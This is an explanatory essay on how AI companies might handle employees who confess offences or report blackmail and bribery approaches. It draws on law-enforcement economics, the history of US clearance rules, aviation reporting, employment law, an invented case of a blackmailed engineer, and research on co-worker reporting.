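If confessing brings only a light penalty, employees may be more willing to break the rules in the first place, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows when a lighter penalty for confession has this effect and when it doesn't.

In their model, an authority catches someone who stays silent with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s*, while someone who confesses receives a smaller penalty *r*. The average penalty for staying silent is *p* × *s*, so an offender will confess if *r* is no more than that. Someone who is still deciding whether to offend compares the gain with *r* or *p* × *s*, whichever is smaller. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, the expected penalty is the same as it would be without a reduction for confessing, so the same people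 offend. But they now confess, and the authority saves the expense of finding them.

In the invented example, the full penalty is $2 million. If the company catches 5% of such offenders, one who stays silent pays $100,000 on average, so a $100,000 penalty for confessing leaves deterrence intact. If it catches 20%, staying silent costs $400,000 on average, and the same $100,000 penalty is too lenient because engineers who stand to gain between $100,000 and $400,000 from the offence, whom the old rule deterred, would now commit it. If it catches only 2%, staying silent costs $40,000 on average, so nobody accepts the offer and it doesn't weaken deterrence.

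The model doesn't include a blackmailer, and adding one changes that last result. An engineer who refuses a blackmailer's demand and doesn't confess is almost certain to be exposed, so *p* rises from 2% to nearly 100%. Paying $100,000 to confess then looks cheap. A company that worries mainly about blackmail can therefore set the penalty for confessing too high to attract petty offenders and still give a blackmailed employee a way out.

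Nobody knows *p*, the chance of detection, at an AI company. Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads and still missed them for nineteen months, so *p* may be low even where the records are good. Employees know even less about it. Kaplow and Shavell accept that some people will stay silent because they underestimate their risk, while others will have good reason to think nobody will catch them. They also observe that the reductions in punishment offered for reporting are often too small to persuade anyone. People who dislike risk will accept a punishment that is certain even if it is somewhat larger than *p* × *s*, which gives a company some room for error.

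Their closing example is an employer that treats staff who admit to drug use or petty theft more gently than staff it catches. The employer then has to do less policing and dismiss fewer people. A footnote adds that early reports can also limit the damage, as when a factory reports its own toxic spill. At an AI company this could easily be the largest benefit, since a security team that hears about a stolen password on the first day may be able to block it before the thief reaches the model weights.

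An employee who senses an investigation may also confess to something trivial in the hope of ending it before it uncovers a more serious offence. Ding's signed statement that he had deleted Google's files had much the same effect, leading the investigator to close the case. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis supports two precautions. The penalty reduction for confessing should start large and shrink as the authority gathers evidence, so a company could withdraw the offer when it begins to question someone. The authority should also keep checking people who confess to minor offences, and reserve its heaviest penalty for those who lie.

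The second precaution comes from a version of the model with several offences of different gravity. If admitting the worst offence costs an employee $100,000, admitting a minor one costs $20,000, and being caught lying costs $2 million in all, the company in the model checks 5% of the employees who report nothing and about 4% of those who admit the minor offence. It checks nobody who admits the worst offence, since they have nothing graver to hide. In practice, an engineer who admits to selling one document may have sold ten, so a company that guards model weights has good reason to check every serious confession in full.

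The arrangement is still unfair to honest colleagues. They get nothing for following the rules, while someone who broke them keeps a job and perhaps a fortune in shares. Two engineers who committed the same offence may also be treated very differently because one confessed a day before the investigators called. Requiring the offender to repay any gains eases some of the resentment. Colleagues also benefit if the rule prevents a theft that would have ruined the company, but they never see that benefit, so it is unlikely to console them much.

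Governments already accept this kind of unfairness in competition law, where a company that reports its own price-fixing cartel can escape prosecution. These corporate schemes often protect the employees involved too, according to Angelucci and Han, who study whether employees should face lighter penalties for reporting their own misconduct. Schemes aimed at individual employees are rare, although the US Justice Department has one for cartels, so there is little evidence of whether colleagues come to tolerate or resent them.

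### When the employer supplied the blackmailer's threat

For four decades the US government had nearly the opposite policy. In 1950 a Senate Subcommittee on Investigations examined the employment of gay people in government, including the claim that they were a security risk because foreign spies could blackmail them. The subcommittee's best-known example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War, though historians have since questioned whether he spied because he was blackmailed.

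President Eisenhower turned this view into a general rule with Executive Order 10450 of April 1953, which listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for judging someone a security risk. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), a study for the Defense Department's research centre PERSEREC, reports that the government removed more than 600 people on this charge over about sixteen months. Some of them worked at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, which held few secrets.

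The policy helped to create the danger it was meant to prevent. Gay officials would lose their careers if they reported a blackmail attempt, so blackmailers had leverage when they threatened to tell the officials' employer. The government also applied its own reasoning inconsistently. In one case, a clearance examiner found an applicant named Wentworth open to coercion even though he had made his homosexuality public. The examiner relied partly on Wentworth's denial of some acts and partly on the belief that gay people as a class were easy to blackmail. An appeals board agreed with the examiner.

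PERSEREC's records gave little support to that belief. Among 117 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1945, Sarbin found six whom the sources identified as gay. Five had volunteered, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the sixth as an accomplice. Sarbin concluded that none had been targeted for blackmail, although one, an Air Force sergeant named Raymond DeChamplain, claimed that Soviet agents had coerced him. DeChamplain was deep in debt and took $3,800 from the KGB. His co-workers already knew that he was gay, but they hadn't told his commanding officer, so the agents may still have been able to threaten him with exposure.

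Six cases from records of known spies can't show how often blackmail was tried. A refusal that Sarbin describes is more informative than any of them. Foreign agents threatened to expose a woman who had kept her lesbianism secret. She refused and reported the attempt, which meant revealing the secret herself. Foreign intelligence services also looked for people with such secrets. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who spied for the Soviet Union, told investigators that his handler had asked him to identify embassy staff with secrets to protect, including gay staff.

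Sarbin concluded that blackmailers have almost no leverage over a person who has disclosed a secret, or is ready to, provided that disclosure is safe. He applied the same reasoning to adultery, bankruptcy, drinking and unprosecuted crimes.

The exclusion ended in stages. AFSA's *Gays in the Foreign Service*, published by the American diplomats' association, describes how the civil service stopped dismissing people for their sexual orientation in the 1970s but kept restricting their security clearances. Courts gradually pushed agencies to show a link between an applicant's orientation and the ability to do the job. In the mid-1990s, GAO's *Security Clearances*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found no evidence that agencies had used sexual orientation as a criterion for civilians and contractors since 1991. The auditors warned that people with bad experiences might not have come forward.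 In August 1995, President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 explicitly barred discrimination by sexual orientation in granting access to secrets. The 1953 order was not repealed until January 2017, according to the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017).

People can respond quickly to such a change, as a small example from Britain shows. In July 1991 the prime minister, John Major, announced an end to the bar on openly gay staff in the diplomatic service. *The ‘spotting a homosexual checklist’*, a history of attitudes at the Foreign Office, describes a diplomat called Paul who came out to his employers within days and kept his job, so nobody could blackmail him any longer by threatening to tell them.

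This history is good evidence that an employer's own penalties can expose staff to blackmail. It is much weaker evidence that the 1995 order made the country safer, because blackmail was already rare among known American spies and was becoming less effective for other reasons. The comparison with crime is also imperfect. Being gay harmed nobody, so the government lost no useful deterrence when it stopped punishing people for it. A company that goes easier on theft does lose some deterrence, which is why Kaplow and Shavell's condition matters for theft but didn't matter in the government's case.

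### How US clearance rules treat a confession now

The current US rules for access to classified information also cover real offences. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees clearances across the government as Security Executive Agent, set them out in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. Officials apply thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, and weigh them against the person's whole life. *What the executive order on marijuana reclassification means for security clearance holders* (2026), a lawyer's commentary published by Federal News Network, treats the directive as still in force.

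SEAD 4 lists voluntary reporting first among the factors an official should consider after learning something worrying about a person who already has a clearance. Guideline E, on personal conduct, treats a secret as a problem in itself if someone could exploit it. It counts in a person's favour any steps that reduce their exposure to pressure. Correcting a lie or an omission also counts, but only if the person does so promptly, in good faith and before anyone confronts them with the facts. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports a similar time limit.

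Guideline J, on criminal conduct, is less favorable to people who confess. An admission counts as evidence of a crime even if no prosecutor brought charges. The mitigating conditions include the passage of time, proof of rehabilitation, and pressure that led the person to commit the act and has since gone, but they do not include confession. Confessing helps only indirectly, through Guideline E and the general factors. One act can also raise concerns under several guidelines. Federal News Network gives the example of marijuana use, which can count as drug misuse, criminal conduct and poor personal conduct.

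SEAD 4 therefore makes confession helpful but not safe. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and the directive creates no rights that can be enforced in court. This uncertainty leaves a blackmailer with a good deal of power. If the engineer in the invented example thinks there is an even chance of losing everything after confessing, the expected cost of confession is just over $1 million, ten times the cost under a firm promise.

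People can keep fearing the clearance process after the rules that justified their fear have changed. Many members of the armed forces, for example, believe that seeking mental health treatment will end their clearance. SEAD 4 forbids officials to draw a negative conclusion from counselling alone, and *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) calls the belief a "pervasive myth". Tens of thousands of cases raised a psychological issue over most of a decade, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most clearances, counted only dozens of people who lost or failed to get one on psychological grounds alone.

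These figures are reassuring about seeking treatment, but they are a poor guide to how officials handle confessed crimes, because depression isn't misconduct. They also leave out people whose condition counted against them alongside debts or drinking, and everyone who was too frightened to seek help. The figures do show that a lenient rule may fail to change behaviour if staff don't believe it. A company could publish yearly totals of self-reports and their outcomes, though if there were only a few cases, colleagues might work out who was involved.

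American agencies are still replacing automatic exclusions with individual judgement. Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution* (2026) reports that new FBI guidance lets recruiters weigh the circumstances of some applicants' past involvement in prostitution instead of rejecting them outright. An applicant who expects automatic rejection has a strong reason to lie on the form, and a blackmailer can then use that lie against them for the rest of their career.

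A private employer that keeps a confessed offender also takes on a legal risk. In many American states, someone harmed by an employee can sue the employer for negligent retention, which means keeping a person it knew, or should have known, was dangerous. A confession makes it very hard for the employer to deny knowing. The risk depends on how closely the later harm resembles the offence. A theft of customer data would be easy to connect to an earlier sale of such data, but difficult to connect to an old tax fraud. A company that cut the employee's access after the confession would have a better defence than one that only recorded it. This risk is a reason to exclude some offences from the promise of no automatic punishment, and to say which ones before anyone confesses.

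### What pilots can report, and what they can't

People who propose safe reporting usually point to aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and barely escaped, but their warning reached only their own colleagues. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such errors, but many didn't trust the agency because it also punished pilots. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

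A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter. The FAA has promised not to use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

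Parts of this design would suit an AI company well. Separating the people who receive reports from those who punish makes the promise of leniency easier to believe. The short deadline encourages prompt reporting, and the limit on repeat use partly addresses the concern about moral hazard. An engineer who typed a password into a fake login page is in much the same position as a pilot who misread a chart.

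Blackmail is different because the secret is often a crime, and the aviation system excludes criminal offences as well as accidents. If a report describes a crime, NASA leaves the name on it and refers it to the Justice Department and the FAA, so a pilot who confessed to smuggling would be giving prosecutors a signed statement. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations either. The system's long record is therefore evidence that people will report honest mistakes when they trust whoever receives the reports, but not evidence about whether they will report a bribe.

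An AI company that wants employees to report bribes as well as mistakes would have to go further than aviation does. No AI company is publicly known to have tried such a rule, so nobody knows how many employees would use or abuse it. The closest existing policies protect people who report problems at work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, protects staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. An engineer who has already taken a bribe also needs to know how the company will treat that offence.

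## What should happen after an employee reports a crime or an approach?

No AI company is known to have published a complete procedure for handling employees' reports of crimes or approaches. Government rules, two well-documented cases of such approaches and employment law suggest what a procedure should contain. It has to begin with training, because an employee who doesn't recognise an approach won't report it.

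### What staff should recognise and report

OpenAI uses stories about spies to train its staff. In one, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in October 2026 in an article carried by Mint, a spy befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, keeps turning up with their own child, and asks about the employee's work during small talk. In another, spies sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man. OpenAI has also warned staff about offers of money and eavesdroppers in cafés, and tells them to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

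The playground story is the more useful of the two because it shows an approach before anyone has asked for a secret. Parents at playgrounds ask each other about work all the time, so a duty to report every curious stranger would overwhelm the security team. It makes more sense to ask employees for a report when someone returns to the subject after a vague answer, wants something that isn't public, offers money or a favour, or threatens to reveal something.

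Staff also need to know whom to tell. After several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed odd behaviour but hadn't known how or to whom to report it, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a staff briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, sets reporting rules for Americans with access to government secrets, including contractors. They must report any attempt to get classified information from them by blackmail, coercion or enticement. They must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drugs. Those with top-secret access must also report marriages, live-in partners and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. All clearance holders get a reminder in yearly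 training, and they can lose their clearance if they fail to report.

SEAD 3 requires clearance holders to report crimes by other clearance holders. They must also report their own arrests, but not their own crimes that the police never discovered. Unless their agency adds a stricter rule, officials with an undetected offence need not mention it until someone uses it to demand secrets, when they are already under pressure. The directive also doesn't promise leniency.

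A private company can't simply copy the SEAD 3 list. American disability law restricts what an employer may ask about medical treatment, and San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, restricts questions about arrests. SEAD 3 also covers close ties with foreign nationals, which for many AI researchers would include their parents. A company does better to ask about requests and offers than about nationality. It could ask staff to mention any job offer from someone close to a foreign government, such as the one a Saudi royal allegedly made to Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, and make clear that receiving one isn't misconduct.

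Corporate policies tend to treat an employee's crime mainly as a warning sign. The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, an American cybersecurity company, lists criminal conduct as one of seven groups of risk indicators, alongside money troubles, drinking and poor performance. Separately, Trellix runs a 24-hour helpline and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation. Neither that ban nor OpenAI's policy on raising concerns specifies how the company would treat a crime committed by the person reporting.

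### Who should take the report

A small reporting desk outside the employee's chain of command should hear the report first. A line manager decides the employee's pay and promotion, may be a friend, and may even be involved. Most managers have never handled a blackmail case and may call the wrong people if frightened. Parts of the US government already use a separate route. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified NSI* directs staff to a secure portal and sends questions to a personnel security office.

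Investigators shouldn't staff the desk either. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* describes an early 2024 advertisement for a specialist to detect insider threats and conduct discreet investigations with the legal and HR departments. The company needs such people, but an employee with something to confess will be slow to call someone whose job is catching leakers. Separating listening from punishing made pilots willing to report to NASA, and it would help here too.

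Someone has to be available to take reports at night and at weekends. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy, a BBC reporter, describes how a criminal gang offered him a share of a ransom if he let it into the BBC's systems through his laptop. On the advice of a senior editor, he played along for three days to see how such deals work. On a Sunday he decided to consult the BBC's security experts the next morning, but the gang lost patience before then and flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one by mistake. He then called the security team. An editor could judge whether the story was worth pursuing, but was less able to judge the danger to the network.

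### What the company can promise

The person taking the report should begin by explaining whom they work for. When that person is a company lawyer, American lawyers call this explanation an *Upjohn warning*, after a 1981 Supreme Court case about when a company's conversations with its lawyers are privileged, meaning that the company can usually keep them out of court. The privilege belongs to the company. *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), by the American Bar Association's WCCC Working Group, offers a model text in which the lawyer says that the company alone may waive the privilege and share the conversation with government agencies without notifying the employee. A company under federal investigation may well do that, because cooperation can earn it more lenient treatment.

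The task force found the right course less obvious when an employee comes to the lawyer unprompted, but it recommended giving the warning whenever a conflict of interest is likely. Confessing a crime nearly always creates one. The task force also worried that a signed, written warning would make people less willing to talk, and it probably would. But an engineer who confesses in the belief that the company's lawyer is their own will feel cheated afterwards, and colleagues will hear about it.

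A company can use its own policy to limit its freedom to inform agencies without notifying the employee. Crowell & Moring's *Upjohn Advisory* (2025), a law firm's version of the warning, puts the wording about this in square brackets, apparently as optional. A company could promise to tell the employee before it tells anyone outside, unless the law or an investigator forbids it. It would then have to change the lawyer's script so that the warning didn't contradict the promise.

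The person who receives the report can reasonably promise that the company won't dismiss the employee automatically, that only people on a named list will learn the details, that the employee's pay will continue, and that the company will pay for an independent lawyer. They can't promise secrecy, immunity from prosecution, or that the employee will regain full access.

American law also limits how far a company can go to protect someone who confesses. *Misprision of felony* is the crime of concealing a federal felony and failing to report it, punishable by up to three years in prison under *18 U.S.C. § 4*. The Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, requires proof that the accused knew of the felony and did something to conceal it. A company doesn't commit this crime merely by failing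 to call the police after a confession, but it may if it deletes the relevant messages.

Courts elsewhere may be less clear. *First Circuit Allows Guilty Plea for Misprision to Stand* (2008) describes how an appeals court in New England upheld a guilty plea without proof that the defendant had concealed anything. The court reviewed the plea only for plain error, so the ruling is weak support for a general duty to report, but it is still a reason to take local legal advice before promising silence. California makes it a crime to accept money for concealing an offence, so a company that asks a thief for repayment must not offer silence in return.

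San Francisco's Fair Chance Ordinance of 2014 may protect an engineer convicted of fraud eight years ago better than one who committed the same fraud and was never caught. The San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *FCO Official Notice* tells employers that they may not ask about or consider a conviction more than seven years old, or an arrest that led to no conviction unless the case is still open. The City of San Francisco's *SF FCO Employer Tool Kit* counts the seven years from the date of sentencing. But the ordinance concerns arrests and convictions, so it doesn't clearly cover an offence that was never prosecuted, and the engineer who was never caught has only the company's own promise for protection.

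When the ordinance allows an employer to consider a conviction, the employer must weigh how old it is and whether the job would give the person a chance to repeat the offence, according to *New San Francisco Law Restricts Employers' Use of Criminal Background Checks*, a guide to the original version by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The City of San Francisco's *Fair Chance Ordinance* states that before dismissing anyone over a record, the employer must give its reasons and allow seven days for a reply. Since 10 August 2026, the employer must also confirm within fourteen days that it has received the reply, the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports. California's Fair Chance Act also applies.

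An employee assistance programme, a counselling service that the employer pays for, offers more privacy. Professional duties and health-privacy law usually prevent the counsellor from telling the employer what someone said, though the counsellor may have to act on a serious threat to an identifiable person or on child abuse. But this privacy also keeps the security team from finding out. A blackmailed engineer who tells only the counsellor still has access to the weights and faces the same demand, so counsellors should know how to put people in touch with the reporting desk.

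British and EU law differ from US law on several of these points. England abolished the crime of misprision of felony (concealing a known felony) in 1967, and its law against taking money for silence allows reasonable compensation for the loss. Legal privilege is narrower in England because the courts treat only staff authorised to seek legal advice for the company as the client, so a lawyer's notes of a talk with an ordinary engineer may not be privileged unless a lawsuit or prosecution is in prospect. Britain also lets many convictions become "spent", after which most employers must disregard them. EU data-protection law allows a company to keep records of criminal offences only where EU or national law permits it, and Britain has a similar rule. A company with offices in San Francisco, London and Paris therefore needs a separate version of its promise to employees for each office.

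### The first days

The first conversation should cover the outsider before the crime. The desk needs to know who made contact, what they want and by when, what the employee has already handed over, and whether anyone is in danger. A full account of an old offence can wait until the employee has a lawyer. Waiting protects the employee from making a careless confession and delays the security team very little.

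The company should then decide whether to change the employee's access. Some reports require no change, but an engineer under active pressure shouldn't be able to copy model weights alone. The company should withdraw that permission for a fixed period, keep paying the engineer, and state in writing that the change isn't disciplinary and that the reason is the outsider's pressure. The statement should omit any criminal record that the company may not lawfully consider. The company also needs to end any open login sessions, since these can stay active after the permission is withdrawn.

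How much access to remove depends on the threat. The BBC and Tidy agreed to disconnect him from everything, including email, which suited a reporter whose account was under attack. Tidy told the gang that he was locked out, and it apologised, repeated its offer, and disappeared when he stopped answering. But a blackmailer who heard the same thing from an engineer would conclude that the engineer had reported the threat. Removing only the dangerous permissions and keeping email and the building pass active is much less noticeable.

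Employees should keep every message and not reply until someone has advised them. They can photograph disappearing messages with a second device. SEAD 3 lists what a report of attempted blackmail should contain, including dates, names, the method of contact, the electronic address and the information sought. A company could ask for nearly the same details. The company should also stop automatically deleting relevant logs.

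The employee may need help unrelated to computers. Someone in debt needs a debt adviser, an addict needs treatment, and a person threatened at home may need somewhere else to stay. The company should also pay for a lawyer who owes it no loyalty. The ABA task force suggested considering separate lawyers for employees even where no conflict of interest is apparent, though it warned that prosecutors had sometimes penalised companies for making joint-defence arrangements with employees. The company can reduce that risk by paying the lawyer without controlling the advice.

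Contacting the FBI early can help stop an attack, as it did at Tesla in 2020. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, travelled to Nevada to recruit an employee to plant malicious software in the company's network, so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which promptly contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, which doesn't name the company. Electrek (2020) reports that the employee then wore a hidden microphone to further meetings with Kriuchkov, and that the FBI also learned about the group's earlier attacks. Electrek says the bribe offer reached $1 million, while MarketBeat's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021) puts it at $500,000. According to MarketBeat, a judge sentenced Kriuchkov to roughly the time he had already served and ordered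 his deportation.

Unlike the Tesla employee, an employee who is being blackmailed over a crime has something to hide from the FBI, and FBI agents can't grant immunity. The employee's lawyer may want a written agreement with prosecutors before the client describes the offence. The company can still report the outsider's demand straight away, but it shouldn't pressure anyone into wearing a microphone.

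These responses fit different kinds of report:

| What the employee reports | Access at first | Consequences at work | Police or FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approach they refused | Usually no change; extra protection for the account | None | FBI, if the outsider wanted protected material or may work for a state |
| A past minor offence | No change, unless someone is using it as a threat | Usually none | The employee decides, with a lawyer |
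| A past serious offence | No solo access to weights until the company has assessed the risk | Depends on the offence; no automatic dismissal unless the policy excludes it | Depends on legal advice; the company promises nothing |
| A continuing offence | Remove whatever the offence makes use of | The offence must stop at once; leniency depends on that | Likely, especially if others are still being harmed |
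| Harm already done to the company | Remove access to the affected systems and save the logs | Repayment or a different job; dismissal is possible, but a prompt and full report counts heavily | FBI, if weights or customer data have left |
| Danger to life | Whatever protects people | Decide later | Emergency services at once, with or without the employee's consent |

The hardest case is an employee who has already harmed the company. Employees must be able to safely report a first small favour for whoever approached them, but a company that never dismisses anyone who reports may keep someone who sold the model weights and confessed only because an arrest was near. A short reporting deadline, such as three days after the favour, separates these cases fairly well, though it penalises an employee who hesitates for a week out of fear.

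### Restoring access and keeping records

Someone from security, someone from HR and a senior person outside the employee's team should decide together when to restore access. The decision should depend on whether the logs match what the employee reported, whether the employee's devices are clean, and whether the outsider can still put pressure on the employee. They shouldn't restore access simply because a fortnight has passed, or wait for an arrest, since many blackmailers work from abroad and will never be caught. If there is a threat to relatives, it may last for years. In that case a permanent move to work of equal pay and standing, agreed with the employee, may be safer for everyone, including the relatives.

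Records of employees' confessions are a security risk because a blackmailer could steal and use them. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Office chat is also an unsuitable place for such records. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the security start-up Cathedral Systems said in late October 2026 that it had reached Anthropic's internal Slack channels. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

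The company should keep the details of an offence in a separate encrypted file that only the desk and the people deciding the case can open, and it should record every time someone opens it. The ordinary personnel file needs only the dates of the access change. The employee should be able to read and correct the account of what they said, unless that would expose an investigation. The encrypted file also needs a deletion date, which a court order or criminal inquiry can postpone.

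### A blackmailed engineer

Owen, an invented engineer, looks after the storage for model weights at a company in San Francisco. Eleven years ago, as a student, he helped sell stolen card numbers and made about $6,000. The police never found out. At nine on a Tuesday evening, a stranger sends him his old chat logs and asks which two colleagues can approve a copy of the weights. The stranger threatens to send the logs to Owen's employer unless Owen answers by Friday. The messages will be deleted automatically after a day.

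Owen photographs them with his wife's phone and uses it to call the reporting desk. The duty officer explains that she works for the company, that she may have to pass on what he tells her, and that the policy rules out automatic dismissal. She asks what the stranger wants and whether Owen has sent anything. He hasn't. When he begins to explain the card fraud, she asks him to save that for his lawyer.

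Owen wants to write back that the company knows everything, but the duty officer advises against it, and Owen doesn't reply. The stranger might publish the logs out of spite, destroy evidence, or target one of the two colleagues, who may have secrets of their own.

Within an hour the security team ends Owen's open logins and removes his permission to copy weights. A colleague takes over his on-call shift, as happens most weeks. If the company had escorted him out and closed his email account instead, his whole team would have known by morning, and they would have learned never to call the desk. The stranger might have found out too, through office gossip or an accomplice inside. Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him, which shows how quickly an open suspension can end an investigation.

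On Wednesday Owen meets a lawyer whom the company pays but does not instruct. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, and frauds that affect a bank within ten, so the lawyer thinks a federal prosecution is very unlikely. She also checks state law and asks whether he has ever denied the offence on an immigration form, which could be a more recent crime. He was born in California, so that problem doesn't arise. With her agreement, the company gives the FBI the stranger's messages, and Owen describes the fraud to the company. The company's promise protects him, though San Francisco's ordinance doesn't clearly do so because he has no conviction.

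The agents ask whether he will keep the stranger talking, and he agrees. On Thursday he sends a message they have approved, asking for more time. Meanwhile the security team reviews a year of logs from his account, as it would after any serious confession, and finds nothing unusual. The team wants to warn the two colleagues, but it asks the agents first because a sudden warning could get back to the stranger.

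The stranger loses patience and on Saturday emails the chat logs to Owen's manager. The company has trained managers to forward such messages to the desk without replying, and he does. He could have done a lot of damage by confronting Owen in front of the team, or by forwarding the email to HR and demanding Owen's dismissal. The duty officer tells the manager only that the company already knows, and asks him to keep it to himself. The stranger has gained nothing by carrying out the threat and can't use it again.

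Three weeks later the FBI still hasn't identified the stranger, but the people deciding Owen's case give him back his access to the storage systems without waiting. He called within an hour, the logs support his account, his devices are clean, and he has told his wife about the fraud, so the stranger can't threaten to tell her either. At first a colleague must approve any copy of the weights. After ninety days without incident they return him to the ordinary rules for his job, and his personnel file shows two dates but no offence.

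## What makes employees willing to report a colleague or the company?

Owen called the reporting desk about himself. When someone in his position stays silent, a colleague is the next person likely to notice, and may see an engineer photographing a screen or hear about a sudden windfall. Employees also notice faults in the company, such as a storage system that too many people can open. A *whistleblower* is someone who reports wrongdoing by colleagues or the organisation, internally or to an authority. Most of the evidence on what makes people report wrongdoing comes from American government offices and company hotlines.

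### Why colleagues stay silent

Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, spied for Israel until a co-worker saw him carry a package of top-secret papers to a car late one Friday and reported it. Pollard's supervisor already had doubts about him, but thought he was a bad employee rather than a security risk. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, another Navy spy, watched him copy a sensitive communications line without permission and knew he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none reported him before his arrest.

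*Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), a study for PERSEREC, uses these cases to introduce a wider problem. American rules required people with security clearances to report worrying behaviour by colleagues, but very few did. The researchers interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 government agencies, then held six discussion groups at two military bases and an intelligence agency, with 20 supervisors and 19 co-workers in all.

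The managers said that most reports came from employees reporting themselves, a few from supervisors and hardly any from co-workers. Earlier PERSEREC research supports that order. In 864 cases from 1998 in which people lost their clearances, the employees themselves supplied 16% to 19% of the damaging information. Supervisors supplied 13% in military cases and about 5% in civilian ones, and co-workers supplied 1% or less. In a random sample of 4,721 routine reinvestigations, co-workers told investigators something relevant in 1% to 3% of the cases where they were interviewed, compared with 16% to 29% for ex-spouses. Most of those files contained nothing to find, so co-workers' unwillingness to speak does not fully explain their low figure.

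People in the discussion groups said they would readily report a clear breach of security. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts, marital trouble or emotional problems, because they couldn't see what these had to do with espionage. One participant described a colleague who reeked of alcohol in the lift. Everyone knew he drank, and he had already been disciplined for it, but the group regarded alcohol as a personal matter. Yet debts and drinking are among the early signs in Shaw and Sellers's critical path, so colleagues tend to keep quiet at the stage when help would be most useful.

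Supervisors and co-workers also feared what a report would do. Supervisors thought that once the security office had a case, they could no longer protect someone who was merely going through a bad time. "With Security, it's the death penalty!" one joked. Some preferred human resources because it had milder penalties available. Co-workers worried that the person they reported would find out who they were, and several complained that nobody told them what happened next. One supervisor had overcome her reluctance and told an investigator about a woman she thought unfit to hold a clearance. The investigators dismissed the report, and the woman had a breakdown soon afterwards. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before reporting anyone again.

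Employees are much more likely to report wrongdoing when it is serious. Wood and Marshall-Mies cite a 1992 survey that asked 13,432 federal employees what wrongdoing they had seen in the past year and whether they had reported it. Of the 23 who had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, 78% reported it. The share was 53% for theft of government money, 37% for theft of property and 35% for using an official position for private gain. The bribery sample is small, but the pattern fits what the discussion groups said.

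### When the organisation already knows

A colleague's silence is only one reason a security team doesn't hear about a problem. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) took serious events that some part of the US Defense Department had already recorded, including positive drug tests, criminal investigations and arrests. They looked for a matching report in the department's personnel security system within one, two and six months of each event. Depending on the type of event, between 65% and 99% had no match, including 91% to 98% of positive drug tests.

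These figures cover failures by everyone who should have passed the information on, so they don't measure how often co-workers keep quiet. The drug tests show this most clearly because a laboratory had already found the problem and no colleague had to inform on anyone. Dickerhoof and her colleagues recommend sending such records to the security system automatically. An AI company could do the same with records of lost laptops and confirmed thefts, so employees wouldn't have to report what another department already knows. It shouldn't include medical or counselling records, because people would stop seeking help.

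### What might make reporting easier

Two scholars whom PERSEREC consulted disagreed about how much any policy could increase reporting. Theodore Sarbin argued that children learn not to tell on their friends and that no directive can undo this. Robert Giacalone also expected few reports, but thought that clearer rules and training would raise the number slightly. The federal survey gives Giacalone's view some support. The share of employees who reported the wrongdoing they saw rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, which may be partly due to a 1989 law protecting federal whistleblowers, according to the survey report. But some agencies also started encouraging staff to speak up in those years, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

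Wood and Marshall-Mies mostly agree with Giacalone. They recommend a short list of serious acts that everyone must report, with examples, and suggest leaving ordinary personal troubles to supervisors and counsellors. PERSEREC later drew up such a list. In *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, Wood, Crawford and Lang based it on a review of the government's overlapping rules. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* now offers the list to companies and universities, and describes the behaviours on it as requiring "little or no speculation".

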